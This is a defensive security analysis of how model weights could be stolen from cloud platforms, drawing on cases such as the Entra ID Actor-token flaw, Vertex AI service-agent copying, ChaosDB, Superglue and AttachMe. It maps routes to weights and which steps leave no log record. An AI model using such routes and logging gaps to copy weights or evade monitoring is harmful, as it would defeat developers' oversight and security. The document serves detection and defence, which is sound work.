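Storm-0558 stole a signing key and Qualys recovered password hashes, so neither case involved model weights leaking through a crash dump. NVIDIA's documentation shows that a full accelerator dump could contain weights. Whether they could leak this way depends mainly on the dump settings and on who can open the files afterwards.

A company that relied on the safeguards Microsoft described might overlook model weights in a crash dump even if every safeguard worked. A credential scanner searches for text that looks like keys or passwords. Weights are long runs of numbers without any such format, so nothing in them would trigger a report. File size would be a better warning, since a 125-gigabyte dump is hard to explain if the developer has excluded accelerator memory from dumps.

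The developer could also compare blocks of the dump with its own weights, and quarantine the file if they matched. This check would catch even a partial copy, as long as the dump stored the weights in the same format. It would have to run before the file left the production network, because an engineer's account on the debugging network might already be compromised.

Stolen weights also cannot be revoked. Microsoft ended Storm-0558's access by revoking the key, then saw the group try other methods almost at once. A developer can replace a decryption key or password that is exposed in an old crash dump, but anyone who has copied the weights can keep using them.

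If the dump came from the provider's host, the provider would have to make the comparison. It could measure the file and see which customer had been using the machine, but on a rented machine it would normally have no copy of that customer's weights to compare against. The developer could supply fingerprints of small blocks of the weights, which would let the provider search the dump for those blocks without receiving the model.

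## The 2025 Entra ID flaw that left no log of reading

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any organisation's tenant on Microsoft's cloud. He needed only a token that Microsoft's own systems issued to him in a test tenant, whereas Storm-0558 had needed a stolen key to forge its tokens. An attacker with such a token could have read a customer's directory of users and permissions, and the customer would have had no record of it. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse. An attacker could have used the flaw as a first step toward model weights stored in Azure, although it did not give direct access to stored files and the case did not involve weights.

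### Tokens that let a service act for anyone

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is the identity system for Microsoft's cloud. It keeps a directory of the users, groups, applications, devices and security policies in each customer's tenant. It also issues tokens to users when they sign in to email or Azure. An account with the highest role, Global Administrator, can change almost anything in the directory.

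Microsoft's services also make requests to one another on behalf of users. For example, when an administrator creates certain groups through Exchange, Microsoft's email service, Exchange has to add those groups to the directory. A cautious design would require Exchange to send proof that the administrator had asked for this. Under Microsoft's older design, the directory accepted Exchange's request without such proof.

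Microsoft already knew this was risky. Six days before Mollema's report, Kannan (2025), a deputy security chief at Microsoft, published *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*. Kannan described services that could assume any user's identity without proof that the user was involved, and warned of the consequences if a service were compromised or a token exposed. By then, more than 200 engineers had removed over 1,000 such cases.

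Exchange used what Microsoft calls Actor tokens. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* traces them to an old component called the Access Control Service, which gave Exchange a signed token that worked for 24 hours with one target service. Exchange then placed that token inside a second one that named the user it was acting for. The second token was unsigned, so Exchange could name any user without contacting Entra ID again.

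Outsiders could get Actor tokens because some companies run part of their email on their own servers and part in Microsoft's cloud. To connect the two, Microsoft let these customers attach their own credential to the Exchange account in their tenant. Anyone with that credential could request the same tokens as Exchange. Mollema's later slides, *Hacking Every Entra ID Tenant With Actor Tokens*, list five Microsoft services whose accounts could request such tokens, including SharePoint Online, which stores files. Applications from other companies could also get Actor tokens, but Microsoft marked those tokens as not valid for impersonation.

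### An interface that did not check the tenant

Until July 2025, an attacker who took over a customer's email server seemed to threaten only the data in that customer's own tenant. A flaw in Azure AD Graph, an old interface that programs use to read and change the directory, removed that limit. Microsoft had planned to retire the interface fully on 1 July 2025, but it was still answering requests two weeks later.

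While preparing a conference talk, Mollema changed the tenant named in the outer token to one where none of his test accounts existed. He expected Azure AD Graph to reject the request, but it returned an error saying it could not find the user, which meant that it had accepted the token. When he supplied the identifier of a real user in another tenant he had access to, it returned the data he requested. Azure AD Graph had checked that Microsoft signed the Actor token, but not that Microsoft had issued it for the tenant in the request. The mail systems in the Storm-0558 case had also checked too little beyond the signature.

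To reach an organisation, an attacker needed its tenant number, which is public, and an internal identifier for one of its users. Mollema thought these identifiers were so easy to find that the attack had no real prerequisites. Guest accounts, which organisations create for each other's staff, also contained them, so an attacker could have moved from tenant to tenant. He expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first compromised, because its consultants often have guest accounts in customers' tenants. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, but no public document shows whether that tenant controlled any storage that held their weights. Mollema tested the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use.

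MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-55241, with the maximum severity score of 10 (*Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, 2025).

Customers had no setting that would have protected them. Conditional Access, Entra ID's tool for sign-in rules, lets a customer require an approved device or location, but Actor tokens bypassed it. Several of Anthropic's ten published controls are rules of this sort. A developer enforcing such rules through Conditional Access would not have stopped someone with an Actor token, because that person never signed in. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, said Microsoft's existing controls had no effect on the method, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*.

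### What each event left in the log

When Microsoft's systems issued an Actor token, they logged nothing for customers. Any such entry would have gone to the attacker's tenant, where the request came from, so the victim would not have seen it. The attacker then created the outer token on their own machine, so Entra ID had no event to record.

Reading the directory also left no log. Azure AD Graph logged individual requests only in a very limited preview, and Mollema knew of no tenant that had this logging. An attacker could therefore have read, without leaving a log, users' personal details, group and role memberships, each application's permissions, the Conditional Access rules, and recovery keys for encrypted laptops if the organisation stored them in Entra ID. Someone impersonating an ordinary user could have read much of this.

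The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had paid for a better log, but in July 2025 no licence included a log that would have recorded these reads. Customers could turn on a request log for the newer interface, Microsoft Graph, and Appel notes in *Closing the Azure AD Graph visibility gap* that many security teams assumed this log also covered the old interface.

Entra ID's audit log usually recorded changes to the directory, unlike reads. If an attacker impersonated a Global Administrator and created an account, the entry would appear under the administrator's name. The only odd detail was that it paired the administrator's sign-in name with the display name of Exchange, because the Actor token involved both. Mollema and two other researchers developed a search that customers could run to find this mismatch. Until he published it, a security team could have mistaken the entry for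 a colleague's routine work. The search had to leave out changes to groups, because Microsoft's products legitimately make some of those with Actor tokens.

Nobody could revoke an Actor token during the 24 hours it was valid, even if a customer noticed misuse. Expiry gave little protection, because the attacker could request another token. An administrator account created with the token would keep working after the token expired, and after Microsoft fixed the flaw, until somebody found and removed it.

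### From the directory to a container of weights

Suppose that in July 2025 a developer kept its weights in an Azure storage container and an attacker used the flaw against its tenant. The token worked only with the directory, which does not hold the weights. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, Microsoft secures Entra ID and Azure resources separately, so even a Global Administrator may be unable to open a storage account. But Global Administrators can give themselves the right to assign access to all the organisation's Azure resources. To reach the weights, the attacker would have had to use that right or take over an account that could already read them.

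| Step towards the weights | Record in the developer's tenant |
|---|---|
| Getting an Actor token | None |
| Reading the directory to find administrators | None |
| Creating a new administrator account | Entra ID's audit log, usually, under the impersonated administrator's name |
| Signing in with the new account | Sign-in log |
| Taking control of access to Azure resources | Directory Activity log, separate from the standard activity log |
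| Granting permission to read the container, or fetching its access key | Azure activity log, on by default |
| Reading the weight files | Storage log, only if the developer had turned on the read category |

With default settings, the developer would have had evidence of the preparations but not of the copying. That evidence would also have been spread across several logs, and a team that watched only the standard activity log would have missed the account taking control of access to Azure resources. Microsoft has since added a log of this event to Entra ID, in preview, according to ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited*.

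An attacker posing as a Global Administrator may also have had a shorter route, because they could add a credential to an existing application. If the developer's model server signed in as an application that accepted added credentials, the attacker could have signed in as that application and used its permission to read the weights. The developer's logs would then have contained no entries for new permissions, because the application already had them. They would have contained an audit entry for the added credential, probably a record of the sign-in and, if the developer logged reads, some entries under the model server's usual identity.

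The read log would still have given an alert developer its best chance of detecting the theft. Elastic's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy*, a guide to investigating downloads from Azure, notes that log entries include the source address and the amount of data returned. A full set of weights sent to an unfamiliar address would be hard to mistake for a server loading them at startup. The developer should also log writes, which is how Microsoft classifies copies and snapshots of stored files, in case someone duplicates the weights inside the storage account before downloading them.

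Tenable's *Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* warns that this logging can be expensive and that Azure records requests on a best-effort basis, so some may be missing. The cost should be modest for a container with a few large files and few readers.

A developer could also have set an alert for any new Global Administrator or any new credential on the application that loads its weights. Such changes are rare, and calling the administrator named in the log would have exposed the impersonation. On this route, the directory change was the first event the developer could have noticed.

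### From the report to publication

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft opened a case the same day. On 15 July it asked him to stop testing. It released a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that the problem was resolved. The public vulnerability entry appeared on 4 September, and Mollema published his full account on 17 September.

Microsoft told customers in its September notice that they did not need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*. Microsoft runs the software, so customers had nothing to repair. But to find out whether someone had used the flaw against them, they had to search their own audit logs, and they did not know what to search for until Mollema's post, 62 days after the fix. By then, a developer that kept its audit log for less than two months had lost every entry from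 the period when the flaw was open. Azure's activity log, which keeps entries for 90 days by default, went back only to 19 June.

Tom Gallagher, a vice-president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told The Stack, a technology news site, "We found no evidence of abuse of this vulnerability". In his post, Mollema attributes this finding to Microsoft's internal telemetry. He was only relaying Microsoft's result and had no access to other organisations' records, though SecurityWeek wrote that he had also found no evidence of abuse.

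Microsoft must therefore have had some internal log that its customers lacked. Such a log could have been good evidence if it recorded both tenants, because an Actor token from one tenant should not appear in a request about another, and any abuse would be easy to find. Microsoft has not published what its telemetry recorded or how far back it went, which matters because Mollema suspects that the protocols date from the early days of Azure. Customers could not check Microsoft's result, as is common with flaws that cross tenants.

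### What Microsoft has changed since

The July fix made Azure AD Graph check which tenant a token came from. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped issuing Actor tokens for that interface to anyone using a credential attached to a service's account in a tenant. This blocked the method Mollema had used to get his token, so only Microsoft's internal services could still obtain such tokens.

Microsoft has since added further restrictions, according to Mollema's slides. Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept Actor tokens, and customers that run some of their own mail servers must now use a separate account instead of sharing Exchange's. He adds that Microsoft's internal use of the tokens "seems to be further reduced", though he is judging from outside the company.

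Microsoft is also trying to get all its services to check tokens with the same well-tested software library, so that no team has to write its own checks. By April 2025, Microsoft was using the library for 90 per cent of the Entra ID tokens issued for its own applications. It has not disclosed whether Azure AD Graph was among the exceptions when Mollema found the flaw three months later.

Reads through the old interface can now leave a record. Elastic's *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* dates the new log to early 2026 and notes that the interface still works in most tenants. According to Microsoft, each entry includes the caller's address, the application, the user, the size of the response and the time the token was issued. If the log captured the request, it would therefore show an administrator's account reading the whole directory from an unknown address, whatever kind of token was used.

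Customers have to turn this log on, and at first doing so did not always work. DeJesus (2026), in *Diagnostic Settings and Logging*, described enabling it in May and receiving no entries, although every other log in the same setup worked. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that the log might not produce entries in every tenant. Elastic and Appel have both shown it working. A developer that relies on the log should make a harmless request through the old interface and check that an entry appears.

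### The tokens Microsoft's own services hold

Fixing the tenant check left the underlying power of Microsoft's services in place. Mollema's Exchange credential belonged to one tenant, but he noted in his slides that Microsoft had one valid for every tenant. Before he found the Azure AD Graph flaw, he had reasoned that someone who took over Exchange Online might be able to impersonate users in other customers' tenants. That attack would have been much harder because it required breaking into one of Microsoft's best-defended services. The intruder would hold the service's own credential, so they would not need to trick the service into misusing its permissions, as in a confused deputy attack.

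A leaked token would have been easier to use. In Mollema's view, anyone with one could have read a whole tenant's data in the service it was issued for, without leaving useful telemetry. A crash dump from an Exchange server might have contained an Actor token that was still valid for hours. Customer Lockbox would not have helped, because the thief's request would have looked like one Microsoft program's request to another, not an engineer's.

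Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use Actor tokens. Its *Securing our future* (2026), a July summary of its security programme, reports that 98.7 per cent of its credentials meet a goal for isolation across boundaries, but does not mention Actor tokens. According to Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, Mollema has said that he worries less about the old design than about internal protocols that outside researchers cannot examine. A developer has the same difficulty, because it can review every account and application in its own tenant without learning which Microsoft services can act as its administrators.

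Mollema could not test Microsoft's national clouds, the separate versions it offers for customers such as the US government, because he had no tenant in any of them. These clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so he thought a token from the public cloud was unlikely to have worked there. He thought an attack between two tenants of the same national cloud probably would have worked, but called this speculation.

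## Copying models through the service accounts of Google's Vertex AI

Google's cloud services, like Microsoft's, have accounts of their own that can reach customers' data. *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that a hostile program on Google's Vertex AI could use these accounts to copy every other model deployed in the same project, the unit in which a Google Cloud customer groups its resources and permissions. The researchers copied real model weights, but only from a project they had set up for testing. If someone had copied a developer's models this way, the developer might have found only routine platform activity in its logs, or nothing.

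### Why the platform has its own accounts

A developer that keeps a model in a Google storage bucket can ask Vertex AI to serve it. Vertex AI then has to read the weight files, and may have to read them again when none of the developer's employees is signed in, such as when it replaces a failed machine at night. Google therefore gives Vertex AI its own service identities, called service agents.

Google Cloud usually creates a service agent when a customer first uses a service, and it automatically gives many agents a role (a set of permissions). The agents are not in the customer's project, so they do not appear in the project's list of service accounts. The console's permissions page also leaves them out unless the customer ticks a box. The customer can change an agent's roles in the project, but the service may stop working if the customer removes too many permissions.

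Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists nine agents for Vertex AI, six of which receive a role automatically. Three of them, including the platform's main agent, share a role that lets them read, change and delete stored files, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Google can add agents at any time, so a developer has to keep checking which ones can read its weights.

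When an agent reads a file and the customer has turned on the data-access log, the log records the agent as the caller. Google Cloud acknowledges that "it can be hard to tell" whom an agent was acting for, and why. For some agents, Google also logs the name of the user who created the job and the job's number. In those cases, an investigator could trace a read of the weights to an employee's account.

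### The 2024 test

The researchers, named in The Hacker News (2024) as Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty, ran their own hostile programs on Vertex AI and recorded what each one could access.

Vertex AI runs customers' programs in "tenant projects", each of which Google owns and reserves for one customer's project. These programs often need data from the customer's storage, which they access through a service agent.

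The first test used a custom job, a program that a customer supplies to train or modify a model. The job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, an account that could read and write every storage bucket and read every BigQuery table in the customer's project. A user needed only permission to create custom jobs to get that access. A junior engineer who was allowed to train small models, but not to open the bucket holding the developer's best weights, could therefore have read that bucket through a job.

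The second test simulated a data scientist who downloads a model from a public repository and deploys it without knowing that it contains hostile code. Unit 42 both made the poisoned model and deployed it. The model ran under a different account, which could read resources in the tenant project but not change them.

Read access was enough to copy the models, because the tenant project held a copy of every model the customer had deployed. The researchers first copied the models' container images, including some from other teams' deployments. They then copied the model files from storage.

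The stored files also included adapters, the extra weights that Google adds to a language model when a customer fine-tunes it, which change how the model behaves. Google had disabled the export button in its console for these fine-tuned models. The researchers copied the adapters but did not report copying the original language model. An adapter does not work without that model, but it contains the results of the customer's training. If a developer had deployed a complete model of its own in this way, the tenant project would have held all its weights.

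The researchers did not reach another customer's models in either test. They did download some of Google's internal software images during the custom job, and could not determine how far that access went.

### Google's repair and the findings of 2026

Google fixed both flaws before Unit 42 published its research, but Unit 42 did not describe the fixes. Google's current documentation says that the default account for a deployed custom model can read that model's files, and advises customers not to rely on the account for anything else. The advice is about what will work for programmers and does not guarantee that the account has no other permissions.

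The training account kept its broad permissions after the repair. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reported that the same Custom Code Service Agent could be reached through Ray on Vertex AI, a feature for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with the platform's read-only "Viewer" role could get full control of the cluster's main machine, take the agent's token and use it to read and write storage buckets. The token could not be used to act as other accounts because its scope was limited.

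Shparaga and Hasson, who work for the security company XM Cyber, found a second route through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. Someone with permission to update an agent could add malicious code to it and steal the token of the service account the agent ran under. That account could read stored files and users' chats. Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change them.

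Unit 42's *Double Agents* described the same weakness in Agent Engine, where the service agent could by default read all the storage buckets in the customer's project (The Hacker News, *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*, March 2026). Google responded by documenting which accounts the platform uses and recommending that customers supply their own account instead. It also changed how its tools deploy agents.

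Unit 42 used the same token to download private software images belonging to Google. An attacker who could also alter those images might have reached every customer whose agents ran on them. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing the images.

An account that can read every bucket in a project can read any model weights the developer keeps in those buckets, though the 2026 studies of service agents did not involve copying weights.

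Another Vertex AI flaw that Unit 42 reported in 2026 could have sent a customer's model to an attacker without involving a service agent. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, Google's software library picked a predictable bucket name and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker who had already claimed that name would have received the files. Google normally logs an upload in the project that owns the bucket, so any log entry would probably have been in the attacker's project.

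### What makes a deputy "confused"

Shparaga and Hasson call both of their attacks confused deputy attacks, but the term usually has a narrower meaning. It usually refers to an attack in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a service with that permission to do it for them. The service uses its own credential and fails to check whether the requester is entitled to the result. In both of Shparaga and Hasson's attacks, the attacker takes a token and uses it directly.

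The distinction affects the repair, because a better check on requesters does not stop an attacker who already has the service's token.

| Problem | Who requests the weights | What makes it possible | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The service, on the attacker's instructions | The service does not check whom it is acting for | Check the requester's account and permissions |
| Stolen credential | The attacker, with the service's token | The attacker can obtain the token and use it | Keep the token away from customers' code, or tie it to one machine |
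| Excessive permissions | Anyone who controls the account | The account can read more than its job requires | Remove the extra permissions |

Excessive permissions increase the damage an attacker can do through the other two problems. In Unit 42's first test, the researchers obtained the service agent's credential and could read all of the project's storage because the agent had excessive permissions.

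Google's Document AI, which extracts information from documents, is a true example of a confused deputy. The user chooses where the service reads a batch of documents and where it writes the results. Vectra AI's *Transitive Access Abuse* points out that the service agent does the reading, so the limits on the user's account do not apply. A user who could not open a bucket could have Document AI read its documents and send the results to a bucket elsewhere. Document AI would be an unlikely way to steal weights because it processes documents, but a service that copied files unchanged would be more dangerous if it had the same weakness.

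### The AppSync flaw

A user could misuse Document AI against their own organisation, while a flaw in AWS AppSync in 2022 let one customer use the service against another. Companies use AppSync to build the interfaces their apps fetch data through. Each customer creates a role that can, for example, read a database, and adds a rule allowing AppSync to use that role.

Many customers' roles trusted the same AppSync service, so AppSync had to make sure that each customer named only roles from its own account. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reported that this check recognised the field containing the role's name only with its usual capitalisation. The rest of AppSync accepted any capitalisation, so a request with unusual capitals skipped the check. An attacker who knew the name of another company's AppSync role could then have AppSync use that role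 and return the company's data.

Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it five days later. The case did not involve model weights. A developer's weights would have been exposed only if it had given an AppSync role access to them, which it would rarely have a reason to do. A similar flaw in a service that loads models would be more serious, because that service's roles need access to the weight files.

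AWS customers can add their own check by requiring, in the rule that lets a service use a role, that the service be acting for a particular account. If the service's own check fails, AWS's identity system should still refuse a request from an attacker's account. According to senyuuri's *Attacking Cloud Service Providers ACSP Chapter 09*, these conditions are optional and customers routinely leave them out. The condition also works only if the service correctly reports whose request it is handling.

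Google's design provides some of this protection automatically. Most Vertex AI service agents are each tied to one project and have that project's number in their names. If a developer lets its project's agent read a bucket, other customers' agents do not get the same permission. This makes it harder for one customer to misuse the service against another, but does not prevent misuse by someone working inside the developer's project.

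### What a developer would see

An AppSync customer's log would have recorded the attack, but with AppSync as the caller and AppSync's address as the source. If the role regularly made the same sort of request, the customer could hardly have told the attack from normal use. In its bulletin, AWS (2022) said it had searched logs going back to the launch of AppSync and found activity only between the researcher's own accounts. AWS could therefore see which customer was behind each request, but the affected customer's log did not include this information.

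Datadog Security Labs suggested two warning signs. An attacker who did not know what a role could do might try many actions and cause a burst of refusals, and might also do something the role had never done before. A thief who knew where the weights were could avoid both signs by using a role that already read those files.

On Vertex AI, the evidence would depend on which copy of the model the thief read. Unit 42 did not report what its tests left in the logs, but its custom job read files in the customer's own project. If a developer had turned on the data-access log, the log should have had an entry for each read. The entries would have named the Custom Code Service Agent, which also reads weights for legitimate work, such as continuing to train a model from a saved copy, so the theft would have looked like training.

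The developer could recognise this copying by comparing the log with its list of training jobs. For example, an engineer might start a job to train a small spam filter, and ten minutes later the service agent might read every weight file of the developer's best model. Neither event is suspicious alone, but training a spam filter doesn't require those files.

The poisoned model read the copies in Google's tenant project. Google owns that project, so the developer probably would not have received a log of the reads, whatever settings it had chosen. Any record Google had would have shown the platform's own account reading model files. To detect the copying, Google would have needed to notice that a machine serving one model was reading another model's files.

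This second copy also makes the first easier to monitor. If Vertex AI serves a model from its own copy, it should need to read the developer's bucket only when the developer imports or deploys a model. A developer that does this twice a month can investigate a third set of reads in the same month. This baseline would work well for a bucket that holds only finished models, but would be much less useful for a research bucket that hundreds of training jobs read every day through the same agent.

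### Restricting the accounts

A developer can replace the default account for a training job or deployed model with one it creates. The developer could let the spam filter job read only its training data, so a request for other weights would fail. Separate accounts also make the log easier to interpret, because each entry shows the account for a particular job or team instead of a shared service agent. Google Cloud allows up to 20 such accounts per project in each region for each service. That should be enough for a few deployed models, but a large research group could not give every job its own account.

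Some of the platform's work still uses Google's accounts:

- The main service agent reads and writes storage for batch inference, in which a model processes many inputs in one job, even if the developer has chosen its own account.
- A default account fetches container images.
- Customers cannot change the permissions of the default account for deployed models, though they can use another account instead.

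If a developer denies a permission to a broad group that includes service agents, Google also recommends exempting those agents so that its services keep working. A rule meant to stop everyone from reading the weights could therefore not apply to the accounts that Unit 42 used.

Keeping the weights in a separate project gives stronger protection, because the agent's default roles apply to its own project and a customer has to grant access before Vertex AI can read a bucket in another. Unit 42 similarly recommended separating test systems from production and allowing very few people to deploy models beside sensitive ones. If a developer ran experiments in one project and served its best model from another, a malicious experiment would run under an agent without access to the weights. But deploying the model still creates a copy in Google's tenant project, which the developer's storage rules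 do not control.

Google now offers a more restricted kind of account for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a separate identity for each agent, so that a customer can give each one only the permissions it needs. Google Cloud says that other accounts cannot impersonate these identities and that different programs do not share them by default. Google also ties their credentials to a certificate, which should stop a thief from using a copied token on another machine. Hostile code inside the agent could still use the agent's permissions, so the developer would also have to limit them.

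These options are for customers that deploy their own models on the platform. Google operates the service that runs Claude there, so it probably chooses the service identities that load Claude's weights and keeps the log of what those identities read. The published research does not show whether anyone could have reached Claude's weights through the flaws in customers' projects.

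## Cross-tenant flaws and the claim that nobody used them

In the attacks that researchers tested on Vertex AI, the attacker used an account belonging to the same customer as the models at risk. A cross-tenant vulnerability, such as the Entra ID flaw, lets one cloud customer reach another's data or accounts. After repairing one, the provider often says it found no evidence that anyone had used it. How far a developer can rely on that assurance depends on the provider's logs, which the developer normally cannot read. Among four such flaws that researchers found between 2021 and 2025, the best-supported assurance was the one AWS gave about its Glue service. None of the four involved model weights, but one in Oracle's cloud could have exposed an entire disk of them.

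### ChaosDB and CosmosEscape in Azure's database service

Cosmos DB is Azure's flagship database service. Each account has a primary key, a long-lived password that lets a program read, change or delete everything in the account's databases. In August 2021 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a way to collect other customers' primary keys.

The flaw was in Jupyter Notebook, a feature for exploring and charting data. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, a series of misconfigurations let a user get from their own notebook into other customers' notebooks and take the keys. Microsoft added the feature in 2019 and, from February 2021, turned it on by default for every new account. Even a customer who never opened a notebook could lose its key, because Microsoft turned the unused feature off only after three days, and a key stolen in that time would have kept working.

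Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of Wiz's report on 12 August. Wiz estimated that attackers could have used the flaw for at least several months, possibly years. On 26 August Microsoft told over 30 per cent of Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys. It told only the customers affected during Wiz's research, which lasted about a week, and Wiz thought most Cosmos DB customers had probably been affected.

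Microsoft said in its notice that it had "no indication that external entities outside the researcher had access" to the customer's key and was "not aware of any data access because of this vulnerability". Wiz answered "We don't know" to the question of whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

In November 2025, Wiz found another route to every customer's primary key. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that Cosmos DB translated Gremlin queries into program code and restricted what that code could do. The restrictions did not fully account for reflection, a feature that lets a program find and use other code while it runs, so the researchers could run their own commands on a gateway, a server that handled many customers' queries.

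From the gateway, they could use a signing key to fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, which an attacker could have searched for a particular company's databases.

Two days after Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November, Microsoft blocked the route the researchers had used, but it did not finish removing the signing key until July 2026. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had to redesign how the service handled credentials because the gateway needed the key for ordinary requests. Wiz's timeline does not show whether Microsoft replaced the key in the meantime. If Microsoft did not, anyone who had already copied the key might have been able to use it for months after the first fix.

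Microsoft told Wiz that it had "conducted extensive reviews of access logs" and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. It added that "no customer data was accessed", a firmer claim than it had made in its 2021 notice. But InfoQ notes that neither company said when the flaw first appeared or what period the reviews covered. Microsoft also published no advisory. Wiz disclosed the flaw on 30 July 2026, 250 days after the first repair, and its account mentions no earlier notice to customers.

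A developer is unlikely to keep a terabyte of weights in Cosmos DB, but it might keep passwords there to the storage that holds the weights. Microsoft's services, including Entra ID, also store data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz says their databases were potentially accessible. Wiz did not report testing whether an attacker could have used those databases to take over a customer's accounts.

### Superglue in AWS

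AWS Glue collects data from different sources and prepares it for uses such as analysis and machine learning. Every customer that uses Glue has at least one role that lets the service act in the customer's account. In September 2021 Orca Security, another cloud security company, found that a Glue feature could expose credentials for the service's own AWS account. Because of a misconfiguration in Glue's internal interface, the researchers could use those credentials to gain full administrative control of the service in a region. They could then use the roles customers had created for Glue, although they tested this only on their own accounts.

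AWS reproduced the flaw within hours and deployed a partial fix worldwide by the next morning. The full fix reached all regions within six days, according to The Stack's *AWS Glue vulnerability let security researchers take over the cloud service*. Neither AWS nor Orca said when the flaw first appeared. Orca researcher Tzah Pahima told The Stack that it put at risk any account that had ever used Glue, unless the customer had deleted the Glue role.

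On 13 January 2022, the day Orca disclosed the flaw, AWS said publicly that it had analysed logs "going back to the launch of the service" and had "conclusively determined" that the only related activity was between accounts the researcher owned. The Stack put this at more than 50 months of logs. AWS told customers they did not need to do anything.

Superglue could have given an attacker direct access to model weights if a developer's Glue role had permission to read them. A role meant for preparing training data would not need that permission, but a developer might have given it access to every storage bucket for convenience.

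### AttachMe in Oracle's cloud

In Oracle's cloud, a storage volume is a virtual disk that a customer can attach to a virtual machine. In June 2022, Wiz engineers noticed that they could attach almost any volume whose identifier they knew, even one that belonged to another customer. According to Wiz's *AttachMe*, Oracle's software did not check whether the user had permission to write to the volume.

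An attacker's machine had to be in the same availability domain, a subdivision of a cloud region, as the target volume, and the volume had to be unattached or set up for sharing between machines. Neither condition gave much protection. A region has at most a few availability domains, and unattached volumes are common because customers often keep backups on them and Oracle keeps a deleted machine's boot volume, which holds its operating system, unless the customer chooses otherwise. Customers did not treat the identifiers as secret, and Wiz found some in public code.

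If a developer had kept weights on such a volume, an attacker could have read the complete files without taking over any of the developer's accounts or machines.

Wiz reported the flaw on 9 June, and Oracle fixed it the next day. Wiz published its account on 20 September, 102 days after the repair, and did not say how long the flaw had existed or mention any notice to customers.

Oracle declined to comment, according to The Daily Swig's *AttachMe Oracle cloud bug exposed volumes to data theft, hijack*. In its July security advisory, Oracle (2022) thanked the researcher, Elad Gabay, for a report, but the credit did not describe the flaw. Customers could learn from Wiz's account that they did not need to repair anything, but not whether anyone had copied their data.

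### Four premises behind "no evidence"

A provider that finds no evidence of exploitation can conclude that none occurred only if four premises hold:

1. The act left a record.
2. The provider kept that record for the whole exposure.
3. The provider could tell misuse from normal use.
4. The provider searched all of the records.

Any of these premises can fail on its own. Some leaks through shared processors may leave no record, and Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how Storm-0558 got its key. The table applies the premises to the four flaws, using the companies' public accounts.

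| Flaw | Left a record | Kept throughout | Misuse recognisable | All searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Probably, when a thief fetched a key | Not stated | Difficult once a thief used the key | Not stated |
| Superglue | Yes, according to AWS | Yes, according to AWS | Probably, by AWS | Apparently |
| AttachMe | Probably, outside the owner's tenancy | Not stated | Yes, if Oracle recorded both owners | No search announced |
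| CosmosEscape | Probably, when a thief fetched a key | Not stated | Difficult for requests from the gateway | Period not stated |

AWS's statement is strongest on the second premise. AWS searched back to Glue's launch, so it covered the whole exposure without having to work out when the flaw first appeared. The statement was also more specific than AWS's bulletin about a flaw in another service, CloudFormation, that Orca disclosed on the same day. In that bulletin, AWS (2022) cited "extensive log analysis" of what the researchers had done and said that customers were unaffected, but it did not say how far back it had searched for earlier intruders.

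The third premise is harder to check for Superglue because Glue constantly uses customers' roles in its normal work. To recognise an intruder, AWS would need to match each use of a role to a job the customer had requested. AWS said the activity was only between the researcher's accounts, which suggests that it could identify both sides of a request, but it did not explain its method. Orca worked with AWS to confirm the result but did not describe examining the logs itself, so its report is not evidence of a second, independent search.

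AWS gave customers a way to check part of its claim. It said that everything Glue does in a customer's account appears in CloudTrail, an AWS logging service that customers control. But on the day of the announcement, CloudTrail's default 90-day history went back only to 15 October 2021. If Orca reported the flaw in September, when it found it, AWS had finished the repair before that date. In that case, only customers that had set up their own log collection, as AWS advises for an ongoing record, would have had entries from before the repair, and by default those entries would not have included reads of S3 files.

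A customer with older records would still have needed to interpret them. AWS says each entry shows whether another AWS service made the request. But, as with AppSync, requests from an intruder acting as Glue could have looked like Glue's normal requests unless the customer checked the entries against its own jobs.

For ChaosDB, an investigator would have had to look for the theft of a primary key from the notebook system and for the key's use to open the database, perhaps weeks later. The theft should stand out if the log shows one customer's notebook requesting another customer's credentials. The use of the key could look like a request from the customer's own application, except for an unfamiliar address or an unusual amount of data. Microsoft could apparently tell which accounts the researchers' week of tests had affected, so it had some record of that week. Microsoft did not say in its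 notice whether it had similar records from earlier months.

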